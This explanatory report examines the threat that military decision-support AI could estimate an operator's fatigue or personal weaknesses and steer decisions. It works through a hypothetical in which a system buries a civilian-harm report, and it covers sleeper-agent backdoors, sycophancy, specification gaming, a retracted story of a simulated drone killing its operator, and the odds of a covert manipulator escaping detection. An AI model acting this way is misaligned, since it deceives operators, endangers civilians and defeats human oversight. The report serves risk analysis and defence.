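# AI systems that model the psychological state of military operators: the manipulation threat in command and control

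## What the threat is and how it could work

Command and control (C2) is the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander directs forces. It includes an operations centre with its screens and radios, the staff officers on shift there, and the rules on who may order what. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists the functions that doctrine assigns to C2 of US nuclear forces: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once a decision is made. A conventional headquarters does broadly the same work.

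Artificial intelligence enters command and control mainly through decision-support systems, which filter information or recommend actions and leave the decision to a person. An operator is anyone in command and control, including a commander, who supervises, approves or acts on what an AI system produces. The manipulation threat is the possibility that such a system could estimate an operator's stress, fatigue or personal weaknesses and use the estimate to delay or steer a decision. This does not require a weapon that fires by itself, because the system influences the person who makes the decision.

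### Decision support in 2026

The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed and the US government owns. It combines drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and maps into one picture for commanders and analysts. About 5,500 Marines used it in a single month, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, and an October 2026 licence opened it to every Marine command. Terrill also reports defence officials' claim that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes, but the figure comes from the department that ran the campaign.

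In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a possible session with such a system. Analysts ask for targets in an area. The software combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts and returns a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks again, and the new option uses a munition with a larger blast radius. The officers and a military lawyer then weigh the risk of losing the target against the added risk to civilians.

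The technology is spreading beyond Maven. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) discusses Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to build a planning and wargaming tool on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Russia, China and Israel are also adopting decision-support systems, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*. Oversight has lagged. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed one official on each of ten Pentagon AI projects, out of more than 300. Three of the ten did not know whether anybody would monitor their system continuously once it was in service, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but the finding matters because continuous monitoring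 is how anyone would discover that a system's behaviour towards its operators had changed after fielding.

Stated policy leaves the most important decisions to people. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a non-binding agreement that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising a nuclear launch. For other weapons, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, according to Oliverio's (2026) summary in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Sources disagree about the directive's scope. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, interpret it as mandating human involvement whenever forces use AI in an operation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways interpret it as covering weapons but not software that only analyses intelligence or ranks courses of action.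 The narrower reading fits Oliverio's summary better.

An officer who keeps the final decision may have less control than it appears. By the time the officer sees a list, the software has ranked, framed and narrowed what is on it, and Annett and Giordano argue that this constrains judgment before the officer starts to deliberate. Oliverio reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made a similar point to a congressional commission in September 2026, saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Neither claim involves a manipulator, but one would work at the same point, between the raw information and the person who approves.

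### The four steps

For the threat to become real, a system would have to do four things:

1. Observe signals from the operator, such as reaction times, tone of voice or past messages.
2. Estimate from them a state or a vulnerability.
3. Predict how a change of wording, timing or omission would alter the operator's decision.
4. Choose the wording, timing or omission that serves some aim.

In a hypothetical case, a watch officer is running an operations centre at 3:40 a.m. while the commander sleeps. She is in the eleventh hour of her shift. A drone is on its way to strike a vehicle depot, and a late report places civilian trucks beside the depot. She has about ten minutes to halt the mission.

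The decision-support system at her desk has access to the shift roster and a log of how quickly she acknowledges alerts. Tonight she is slow, so the system computes a high probability of fatigue. It also has a score, based on months of earlier shifts, for her reluctance to wake the commander. Fatigue is an operator state, a passing condition. Her reluctance is a personal vulnerability, meaning a lasting trait or private circumstance that makes a person easier to pressure or mislead. Together with a forecast of her likely reactions, these form an operator model. The logs also show that when she is tired she reads the top of a list and seldom opens attachments, and that she usually accepts a proposal to look again later. The system therefore lists the report about the trucks fourth, under an accurate but dull heading, and places a suggestion above it to reassess in fifteen minutes. Everything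 on her screen is true, but she accepts the suggestion and the ten minutes run out while she waits.

The same system would be a safety feature with a different last step. It would observe her, estimate her state and predict her behaviour in the same way, but after detecting her fatigue it could put the trucks at the top of the list and alert a second officer. Proof that software can recognise a tired person, or forecast what that person will do, is therefore proof of a component that protective and hostile uses share. The threat depends on the final choice and the purpose it serves.

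It also matters that she faced a stop decision, one that halts an action or switches a system off. A manipulator seeking an improper release decision, one that permits an action such as opening fire, must get somebody to act. But a mission already under way continues by default, so a manipulator can defeat a stop decision just by delaying it.

### Where the aim could come from

Here, a system's "aim" means a result that instructions, training or tampering have made it select for. A system can have an aim in this sense without wanting anything.

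The most familiar possibility is an outside attacker who has compromised the system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how an adversary could corrupt a model's training data, feed it false sensor readings during operations, or plant a "sleeper agent", a behaviour that stays dormant in testing and appears when a trigger condition occurs. They cite research in which such behaviour persisted despite standard safety measures. According to Homeland Security Newswire's article, a decision-support system becomes both more useful and more exposed as it takes in more data, which is a reason to expect attempted attacks. Both works mainly concern attacks that would make a system wrong about the battlefield. An attack that left the battlefield picture intact and changed only how the software presents it to a particular officer would go a step further and be harder to notice by checking facts.

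The aim might instead come from whoever built or owns the system. A contractor's payment might depend on completed missions, for example, or a headquarters might want fewer aborted missions and have the software adjusted to reduce them. There is little evidence for this. Annett and Giordano argue that as systems gain autonomy, human authority shifts to the people who design, program and authorise them. If they are right, designers have the means to steer operators, though they do not allege that any designer has done so.

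A system could also learn to manipulate operators during training without anyone intending it. If developers reward a model whenever officers accept its recommendations, training will favour whatever wins acceptance, and exploiting a tired officer's habits may work as well as presenting a sound argument. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list two related failures. In specification gaming, a model satisfies the measure its trainers used but not what they meant, for instance by favouring low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. In sycophancy, a model produces what the reader hopes to see, such as a low estimate of civilian harm when an accurate one would complicate the mission. Sycophancy is closer to the manipulation threat because the output depends on the person reading it. Researchers have observed these failures in experiments with advanced models, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider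 it plausible that they would also occur in military operations.

### Manipulation, persuasion and automation bias

Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its aim, deceiving, or exploiting a weakness, whereas persuasion openly offers reasons that the other person can inspect and reject. If the system had prominently displayed the report about the trucks and argued that they would be clear of the depot before the strike, it might have persuaded the watch officer, even wrongly, but it would not have manipulated her. One test for manipulation is whether the influence would still work if she knew about it. This test works well for hidden aims and lies but is less reliable for exploited weaknesses, because knowing that she is exhausted does not make her less exhausted.

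Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes it as over-reliance that can persist despite contradictory evidence. It can cause harm even without a manipulator. If the software had ranked the report fourth because of a crude sorting rule, and the officer had trusted the ranking, the trucks would have been in the same danger. Investigators and experimenters have measured such over-reliance, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares it between the US Military Academy and the general public. An officer who rarely checks recommendations is also easier to manipulate.

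Researchers disagree about whether openly hostile AI or seemingly friendly AI deserves more worry. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human-AI interaction at MIT, thinks the greater danger is AI that "appears friendly but subtly manipulates our behaviour", as he wrote to the reporter of Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?*. His own research is on AI companions, chatbots that people use for company, and the magazine extended his concern to weapons. A staff officer with a checklist and a colleague at the next desk is in a very different position from someone who seeks out a companion at home.

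Kahn argues that the main risk lies in how people use these systems and sometimes over-rely on them, not in the technology itself. She also denies that adding a human always helps. US Navy pilots, for example, keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles it more reliably than they do. She recommends testing, doctrine and rigorous training, which armed forces have unusual control over. ARI, a US advocacy group, puts more of the blame on working conditions, arguing that short decision windows and the speed of machines turn supervision into rubber-stamping. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who wrote on nuclear command, has faulted the institution. He told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a career field that had withered for two decades, according to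 The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Kahn's essay argues against people who fear autonomous weapons and does not discuss software that models its user. Over-reliance is much better supported than manipulation as an explanation of what has gone wrong so far. The remaining disagreement is over remedies. Testing and training address a system that treats every operator alike. But if the output varies with the operator's condition, a daytime trial with rested staff could miss the problem, and a check on whether each statement was true would have passed everything on the watch officer's screen.

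### The 2023 drone story and the public record

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference at the Royal Aeronautical Society in London about a simulation in which a drone attacked its operator. According to Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but the operator had to approve each strike. When the operator refused, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

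None of this happened, even in a simulation. An Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such test, and Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* reports that he still called the result a "plausible outcome". That comment carries only the weight of an informed officer's forecast. By the time of the denial, several outlets had reported the story as a real event, and Task & Purpose's corrected article still has "simulation" in its headline.

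The episode is a reason to grade evidence before using it. A thought experiment shows that an outcome is conceivable. A simulation shows that a particular program produced it under particular rules. An experiment with human subjects shows an effect on those people, who may be students or paid volunteers rather than trained staff. Only a documented event in service shows that the outcome occurred in a working command. The watch officer scenario and Hamilton's drone are both thought experiments, the lowest grade. Even a real simulation of Hamilton's scenario would have been poor evidence of manipulation, because the drone removed its operator and did not try to influence a decision.

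A search found no publicly documented military case in which a decision-support system modelled its operator and used the model to steer a decision. This does not show that no such case exists. Armed forces classify much of what goes wrong in their command posts, and the log entry for an officer who halts a mission too late looks much the same whether she was tired, had a badly designed screen or was steered by the system.

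The closest real incident came to light in September 2026, when CNN reported that US forces had almost boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the account rests on four anonymous sources. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined secret signals intelligence with public material and produced the false conclusion that the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard report and sent it out. Commanders treated it as accurate, and aircraft were already in the air.

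Nothing in these accounts suggests that the chatbot held any estimate of the analyst or that its error served an aim. None of the four steps took place. If the sources are right, the incident shows how far an unchecked output can travel when it looks like any other report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the same sources knew of similar earlier errors and of no joint standard for catching them. The operation stopped because officials examined the report more closely before the boarding and found that a chatbot had supplied its contents.

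## Reading stress and fatigue from sensors, voice and behaviour

To manipulate the watch officer, a system would first have to observe her and estimate her state. Researchers have worked on both steps for more than twenty years, often with military funding and usually to protect the people they measure. They have had real success when the software already has data on a person, but much less with new people.

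Most of this research estimates mental workload, roughly the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* quotes a complaint that forty years of interest in workload have produced no universally accepted definition. Experimenters make a task harder in steps, or ask people afterwards how hard it was, and then train software to predict the difficulty level or the rating from bodily signals. Workload is distinct from fatigue, since a sentry with nothing to do can be exhausted.

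### Augmented Cognition

The military work grew out of Augmented Cognition, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. Its premise was that computers had begun to deliver information faster than people could absorb it, so the computer should measure the operator's spare capacity and adapt. *DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment (TIE)* (St. John, Kobus and Morrison, 2003) gives the example of a command system that assigns each new task to the operator with the most spare capacity, or filters information to suit what an operator can take in.

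In March 2003 eleven research groups spent four days testing 20 "gauges", each of which turned a sensor's output into a running estimate of mental activity. The sensors measured brain activity, pupils, heartbeat, sweat, posture and the pressure of a hand on a mouse. Participants played a simplified version of naval air defence, watching 6 to 24 aircraft on a screen and deciding which to warn and which to engage. Eleven gauges tracked at least one of the changes the experimenters made to the task's difficulty, and five more showed promise.

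Most gauges worked on some participants and not on others. Two of the few that worked on every participant used only mouse clicks and mouse pressure. But more aircraft also mean more clicking, so these gauges may have partly measured the task. St. John and colleagues point out that a gauge of severe anxiety might have had nothing to detect, because mistakes in the game had no serious consequences.

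In the next phase, four companies built prototypes that acted on the estimate. *DARPA Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress* (Morrison, Kobus and Brown, 2006) reports that Boeing's station for an operator of several drones classified the operator's state with 92% accuracy in under a second. Lockheed Martin's prototype, built for the officer who assigns Tomahawk missiles to targets, distinguished high from low memory load in over 90% of trials and changed the order in which it presented information when the load was high. The programme itself reported performance gains of 241% for Boeing and 642% for Lockheed Martin, measured against its own targets. These figures cover only the mental function each team set out to relieve, which for Lockheed Martin was handling remembered items, and do not measure how well the operator did the whole job.

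The Lockheed Martin prototype resembles a manipulative system in its construction, because it estimated the mental state of a person directing missiles and altered the screen in response. But it had no hostile aim, and its designers, rather than the software, had worked out beforehand how the new order on the screen would affect the officer's performance.

AFCEA, a US association for military communications, reports that the work later shifted from operations towards training, where teams could check the sensor data against video. Henry Girolamo, a technology manager at an Army research centre, said that before deployment, experts would have to decide whether the information was good enough to make commanders change how they communicate with their team leaders.

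### Heart, eyes, face and brain

Heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, generally falls as mental effort rises because the nervous system shifts towards arousal, according to *Fuzzy-Based Sensor Fusion for Cognitive Load Assessment in Inclusive Manufacturing Strategies*. The same shift makes the skin sweat slightly and conduct electricity better.

Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress During Real Flight*, measured both signals and skin temperature with a chest strap and a wristband on 35 pilots in a Cessna 172. Each pilot flew a take-off, a steep turn, a stall and a landing, and rated the workload and stress of each. The software was then tested on whether it could detect when a pilot had found a manoeuvre harder than that pilot's other ratings, and other pilots' ratings of the manoeuvre,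 would predict. This is a demanding test because recognising that landings are hard is not enough to pass it. Some forms of heart-rate variability proved almost useless over manoeuvres that lasted a minute or two, since they need at least three minutes of recording, which is a long time for an officer with ten minutes to stop a strike.

Pupils widen with mental effort, though they also widen in dim light. In *One size does not fit all*, Vogl, O'Brien and St. Onge (2025) combined pupil size with heart signals at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Their software separated easy from hard sessions on a flight-like computer task with 70.5% accuracy, and predicted whether people would rate a session as high or low workload with 80.4% accuracy. They compare predicting these ratings to "reading the subject's mind". But they had only three subjects, all civilians and some of them members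 of the research team. The easy-or-hard test also left out the middle levels of difficulty. Models built for one person were 13% more accurate on average than models built on pooled data from all three.

A webcam can replace the wearable equipment. Sale, Stolar and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking*, filmed 72 people handling four tasks at once under low, moderate and high load. Two of the researchers work for Australia's defence department. As the load rose, participants' eyes narrowed, they probably blinked more often, and at the highest load their heads moved faster. Sale and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes came from the layout of the task. Busy participants looked down more because the displays and keyboard required it, so software trained on this setup might do worse on another.

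Electrodes on the scalp give a more direct measure by recording the brain's electrical activity. In *ProtoGIB-Workload*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded this activity in eight air traffic controllers during five simulated scenarios that ranged from rest to an emergency. They also tested their method on two public datasets in which people either rested or worked on a task.

The table compares the software's scores on people whose data helped train it with its scores on people it had never measured. The pilots' scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms.

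| Signal and people | Known person | New person | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity, 8 air traffic controllers, five levels | 82% | 29% | 20% |
| Brain activity, 48 people, rest or multitasking | 96% | 81% | 50% |
| Brain activity, 36 people, rest or mental arithmetic | 88% | 75% | 50% |
| Face and eye movement, 72 people, three levels | 85% | 43% | 33% |
| Heart and skin, 35 pilots, higher or lower stress than expected | 0.85 | 0.61 | about 0.5 |

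The pilots' score of 0.85 is probably too high, because overlapping slices of the same manoeuvre could appear in both the training and test data. A stricter test gave unstable results. Xu and colleagues conclude that the most plausible near-term use is post-flight debriefing.

Bodily signals vary more between people than they do between calm and strain in the same person. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which the pattern of connections in a person's brain acts as an individual signature. Two recordings of one person doing different tasks are often more alike than recordings of two people doing the same task. Software can therefore score well by learning to recognise particular people and how each of them looks under load, which doesn't help it assess anyone else.

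Trained military staff may be even harder to read. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* describes a simulator study of 14 experienced F-16 pilots. The pilots reported rising effort as the mission went on, but brain, heart and skin measures did not reliably distinguish between levels of workload and explained only 2.2% of the variation in the pilots' ratings. The researchers attributed this partly to individual differences, the pilots' own ways of managing workload, and modest differences between the conditions. *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* finds that poor signals from wearable sensors also still restrict live monitoring in the field. Monitoring is easier in an operations centre, where people sit indoors at fixed desks.

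The same few officers use a decision-support system on every shift, so the loss of accuracy on new people is less of an obstacle to a manipulator. Sale and colleagues found that a model built for one person reached 50% accuracy after two minutes of recording at each load level and 73% with more data, when it was still improving. A covert system would not have the experimenters' record of how heavy the load was at every moment, but it could use a rough substitute, such as the number of alerts and messages it had just sent to the desk.

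### Voice, typing and response times

Speech and keystrokes require no new sensors, because command posts already record radio traffic and computers log what their users do. Stress tends to tighten the muscles around the vocal cords and raise the pitch of the voice, and it can also change the pace of speech. A head cold, a noisy room or good news can also change how someone speaks. None of the experiments in the table used voice, and a voice measure's accuracy in a quiet laboratory would be weak evidence of its accuracy on a shared radio channel.

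A typing measure uses the gaps between keystrokes, how long each key is held down and the number of corrections. It would need a baseline for each person, because typing varies more between fast and slow typists than it does for one person between a good day and a bad one. It would also need officers to type often, but they spend much of a watch reading and listening.

Response times are simpler to obtain. In a study by Sale and colleagues, participants answered both radio calls and warning lights more slowly at each increase in load. As the load rose, their accuracy improved on the radio task but fell on a steering task. A slow answer can therefore come from a person who is busy and performing well. Software using only measures of task performance identified the load level 55% of the time, compared with 85% using the webcam and 33% by guessing. The watch officer's system had only a log of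 how quickly she acknowledged alerts, which would have been one of the weaker signals.

### Fatigue from the duty roster

That system also had the shift roster, and fatigue is the one state that software can estimate without observing the person. Biomathematical fatigue models calculate it from hours of sleep, hours awake and the time of day. A well-known military example is SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue and Task Effectiveness), which Steven Hursh and colleagues developed for the US armed forces. Planners use it through scheduling software to compare rosters before anyone works them.

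SAFTE treats sleep as a reservoir that holds 2,880 units when full. Each minute awake drains half a unit, and sleep refills it. The model expresses performance as a percentage of a rested person's:

effectiveness = 100 × (units left ÷ 2,880) + time-of-day adjustment + adjustment for grogginess after waking

Suppose the watch officer woke at 7 a.m. with a full reservoir and did not nap before her shift. At 3:40 a.m. she has been awake for 1,240 minutes and has used 620 units, which leaves 78% of the reservoir. The body clock is near its lowest point at that hour, so the model subtracts about ten more points. The resulting estimate is a little under 70%, and producing it required no camera, wristband or cooperation from her.

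The estimate depends on the accuracy of the sleep data. A roster shows when an officer was free to sleep, but she may have been up with a sick child. The model also predicts an average, so two officers with the same shift and recorded sleep get the same score, even though people differ considerably in how well they withstand lost sleep. The roster is therefore more useful for predicting when officers will be vulnerable than for identifying which ones, but that could be enough for an attacker deciding when to act against a headquarters.

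### RAID: estimating morale from behaviour

A second DARPA programme, RAID, estimated an enemy's emotional state from how he moved and fought. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments from 2005. Experienced wargamers controlled 20 insurgent teams in a simulated city against a commander assisted by either the RAID software or a human staff of four. The organisers assigned emotions to certain insurgent teams, and the players acted these out through their moves. In the second experiment, the software and the staff generally identified the same demoralised or unenthusiastic teams, but the software did so 10 to 15 minutes sooner.

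The software worked from each team's location, strength, orientation and movement, using a network of probabilities that linked actions to emotions and goals. It compared a team's current actions with its earlier ones and adjusted its estimate of the team's emotions and goals. It then simulated many possible continuations to forecast the team's behaviour. In one mission, it labelled a team on the commander's flank "cowardly". The commander kept advancing without reinforcing the flank, and the team never attacked.

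This covers observation, estimation and prediction, and a commander acted on the result. The experiment was easier than real life in two ways. All the information about positions and movements was complete and correct, which never happens in battle, and the players were acting. A wargamer who has to express cowardice by moving symbols on a map will probably make recognisable moves, whereas a frightened soldier may hide his fear. The benefit to the commander was also uncertain. In the second experiment, his average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff, a difference that was not statistically significant.

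Even so, a decision-support system has one of RAID's advantages when it observes its own operator. It can log every click, opened attachment and delay on its screen without error.

### ASIST: AI advisers that infer beliefs

DARPA's ASIST programme (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams) tried to build AI advisers that infer what their human teammates believe and use this to help them. *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested six AI agents on this kind of inference. Sixty-four teams of three, mostly young Minecraft players recruited online, searched a virtual building for victims and left numbered markers for one another. Two players in each team had a key in which marker 1 meant an empty room and marker 2 meant a victim. The third player's key reversed these meanings. The agents had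 to work out which key each player had and predict whether the player with the reversed key would enter a marked room.

The agents did better than guessing in nearly all cases. Human observers did better than every agent on every measure, by a wider margin when identifying false beliefs than when predicting a team's final score. The players had no reason to hide what they believed, and the researchers had planted the false belief, so the agents were looking for a known kind of mistake.

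In a later ASIST study, the agents gave advice by text message. They could see everything the players did and had the results of questionnaires and tests the players had taken beforehand, including a test of recognising emotions from pictures of eyes. Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) compared the types of message with the teams' scores in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*. Teams scored higher when information or progress updates made up a larger share of their messages (correlations of 0.32 and 0.25), and lower when encouragement did (−0.24). One team received the message "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes.

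These correlations do not establish that the advice changed the scores, since struggling teams may simply receive more encouragement. They also do not show whether teams did better with an adviser than without one. *TRIBE* (2026), an analysis of the players' conversations, reports that the study included teams with a human adviser and teams with none. Williams and colleagues did not use those teams for comparison. *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, by researchers who worked with the ASIST data, claims that the advisers improved how teams carried out the task and could be especially valuable to weaker teams, but this claim is weak evidence that ASIST teams improved.

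*A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the advisers could handle the ASIST tasks, perhaps even optimally, without modelling anybody's mind, so a higher score would not prove that inferring beliefs had produced it. Better evidence that software can help a team comes from outside ASIST. *Socratic* (2025) tested an AI coach that learns a model of how a team behaves and steps in only occasionally. On one task, teams with the coach averaged 90.8, after a deduction for the time its interventions took, while teams without it averaged 78.6.

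### The case for monitoring

Armed forces have good reasons to want such systems, because the usual ways of detecting fatigue and overload are slow. Operators fill in questionnaires after the task, and their performance may not drop noticeably until after they have made a mistake. Vogl and colleagues note that a person who once controlled one component may now have to supervise three automated systems. They want monitoring to trigger a countermeasure before performance declines. A roster model could have helped the watch officer before her shift began by showing her headquarters that the roster would leave a tired person alone at the worst hour of the night. A ban on all such estimates would lose these benefits and would not stop an attacker who had already compromised the system.

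### False alarms and the value of a weak signal

Accuracy figures make a detector sound more dependable than it is when the condition it looks for is uncommon. Suppose that an operator is overloaded 10% of the time, and that a detector has 80% sensitivity (it raises an alarm in 80% of the moments when she is overloaded) and 80% specificity (it stays silent in 80% of the moments when she is not). This detector is better than most of those in the table when tested on new people.

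The operator is overloaded in 100 of 1,000 moments, and the detector catches 80 of them. It also raises 180 false alarms in the other 900 moments, so 80 of its 260 alarms, or 31%, are correct.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common overload is. If a roster model identifies a stretch of the night when operators are overloaded 40% of the time, the same detector gives 320 true alarms and 120 false ones per 1,000 moments, so 73% of its alarms are correct. Combining a weak sensor with a crude schedule can be much more informative than using either alone.

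For a protective system, 180 false alarms are a serious problem. If each one wakes a second officer, the staff will soon ignore them or switch the system off. The designer can instead make the system respond in a less disruptive way, such as moving an urgent report to the top of the list, which does little harm if the operator is fine.

A manipulator can also choose a low-risk response, and nobody has to see its false alarms. If it moves a report down the screen of an officer who is wide awake, she will probably read it anyway and notice nothing unusual. Acting on the 260 alarms would catch her overloaded 80 times, about three times the 26 expected from acting at 260 random moments, even though more than two-thirds of the alarms are false.

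But if failed attempts have no consequences for the manipulator, it doesn't need a detector. It could lower every inconvenient report at every hour and catch all 100 overloaded moments. Estimating the officer's state is useful only if attempts are limited or carry a risk of discovery. Suppose each attempt on an alert officer has a 1% chance of exposing the system. After 180 such attempts, there is about an 84% chance that somebody has noticed, and after 900, discovery is practically certain. The detector would delay discovery but probably not prevent it, unless the manipulator saved its attempts for a few important decisions.

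However, a manipulator can seldom choose when an important decision will arise. With the report about the trucks, the manipulator had only one chance and would be relying on an alarm that is right 31% of the time, or 73% on a bad night. Overload also doesn't reliably predict how a person will react. Sale and colleagues' participants became more accurate on the radio task as the load increased, and a tired officer may respond to uncertainty by halting everything. To predict that this officer would put off the decision, the system needed its record of her reluctance to wake the commander. Heart monitors and rosters don't measure that reluctance, but her past behaviour or messages might reveal it.

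## Inferring personal vulnerabilities from written communications

The watch officer's messages could reveal her reluctance to wake her commander. She might have told a friend on another shift that he humiliated her the last time she woke him, and a language model would only have to read the sentence. If she never mentioned it, the model would have to guess her reluctance from the way she writes. Such guesses are much less reliable, and nearly all the evidence on them comes from civilians talking or writing about their own lives.

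### Age, location and income

Attribute inference means guessing personal facts about someone from their writing. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines the attacker as someone who uses an existing language model without modifying it and adjusts only the wording of the request. The attacker therefore needs the person's texts but no training data.

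The best-known early test, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), used 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. The researchers read every profile and recorded what they could work out about the writer: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. Nine models then guessed the same details. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time. It was more accurate on sex (98%) and location (86%) than on age (78%) and income (63%). In one illustration, GPT-4 placed a writer in Melbourne because of a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre particularly common there. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and took about a 240th of the time.

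These percentages measure agreement with careful readers, because nobody checked the answers with the writers themselves. The test left out facts the readers could not establish with reasonable confidence, and it drew on forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. GPT-4 would have done worse on 520 strangers chosen regardless of what they had written.

What newer models can infer from text still depends on what the text contains. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested six models on synthetic profiles, first with text alone and then with images added. The average score for inferring sex rose from 18.5 out of 100 to 92.9 when images were added, and Google's Gemini reached 99.8. GPT-4 had done almost perfectly on Reddit comments two years earlier, so the text-only score was probably low because the synthetic posts contained few clues. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026)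 sets a harder task, inferring a fact from a single comment, and runs every model on local hardware. An attacker inside a closed military network could also run models locally, without contacting an AI company's servers.

A headquarters already has its officers' ages, home addresses and qualifications on file, and can largely work out their pay from rank and length of service. Inferring such details from messages is more useful to a foreign intelligence service that has obtained the messages and wants to know who wrote them. A system trying to steer the watch officer would need to know something about her character or troubles.

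### Personality, distress and susceptibility to pressure

Psychologists commonly describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which is a tendency towards worry and low mood. Researchers can compare a model's estimates of these traits with people's own answers to a questionnaire. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a study in which estimates by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from Facebook posts correlated with the users' answers at 0.29 to 0.33, and another in which ChatGPT-4 reached roughly 0.25 to 0.40 on written text. A correlation of 0 would mean the estimates were useless, and 1 would mean they were perfect. At 0.3, software that sorted people into above and below average on a trait would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

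The same paper also cites a much more impressive figure, an R² above 0.89, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.94. That figure measures how well a model reproduces the relationships between traits across a population, such as whether anxious people also tend to be less outgoing. A model can reproduce these relationships and still be wrong about a particular officer.

Better methods help somewhat. In *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) found that GPT-4o and its smaller version were more accurate when they first estimated a person's answers to ten questionnaire items and then calculated the traits from those answers. According to *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), earlier evaluations relied largely on synthetic text or on labels from crowd workers. That study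 used 555 interviews, each paired with the speaker's own questionnaire. This is a sounder comparison, but the interviewers asked people to reflect on recent emotional and social experiences, which officers on watch seldom do in writing.

A much older experiment reached similar correlations with far less text. *Proactive Insider Threat Detection through Graph Learning and Psychological Context* (Brdiczka, Liu and colleagues, 2012) was written for ADAMS, a DARPA programme that looked for trusted staff who might turn against their organisation. It reports on 1,040 players of the online game World of Warcraft who filled in a personality questionnaire. Software guessed their personalities mainly from the names of their characters and guilds (the clubs they belonged to), and its guesses correlated with the questionnaire answers at 0.25 to 0.4. The players had about three characters each, so the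 software may have scored partly by recognising players it had already seen. Even so, its results are not clearly different from GPT-4's, which suggests that what people reveal in their writing limits accuracy at least as much as the software does.

The evidence on distress is thinner. Zhu and colleagues found that the models performed differently on participants with at least one symptom of depression than on those with none. This shows that depression affects how well a model infers personality, not that a model can detect depression. It is also a reason for caution in using such a model on people under strain.

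Some ADAMS software looked for distress. In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues describe a fraud detector that searched for growing anxiety, either in a person's messages or in early log-ins and late log-outs. A sabotage detector looked for open hostility towards the employer or a shrinking circle of contacts. The researchers scored these detectors on whether they found planted misconduct, so the results don't show how often employees who appeared anxious by these measures actually were. Detectors built around a specific scenario like these also generally did worse than a combination of general-purpose statistical detectors.

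None of these studies measures how accurately text predicts susceptibility to pressure. A proper test would need people's messages and a record of who later gave way under pressure. A trait score is a poor substitute. If text predicts a trait with a correlation of 0.3, the trait predicts giving way with a correlation of 0.3, and the text holds no other clue about who will give way, then the text predicts giving way with a correlation of only 0.09. Sorting people by it would be right about 53% of the time.

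Brdiczka and colleagues cite research showing that many American spies suffered a major personal loss before they began spying. That research studied known spies, but the great majority of people who lose a parent or a marriage never betray anybody. The researchers expect most angry employees to have traits that hold them back from extreme acts.

### A debt in a message and a guess from style

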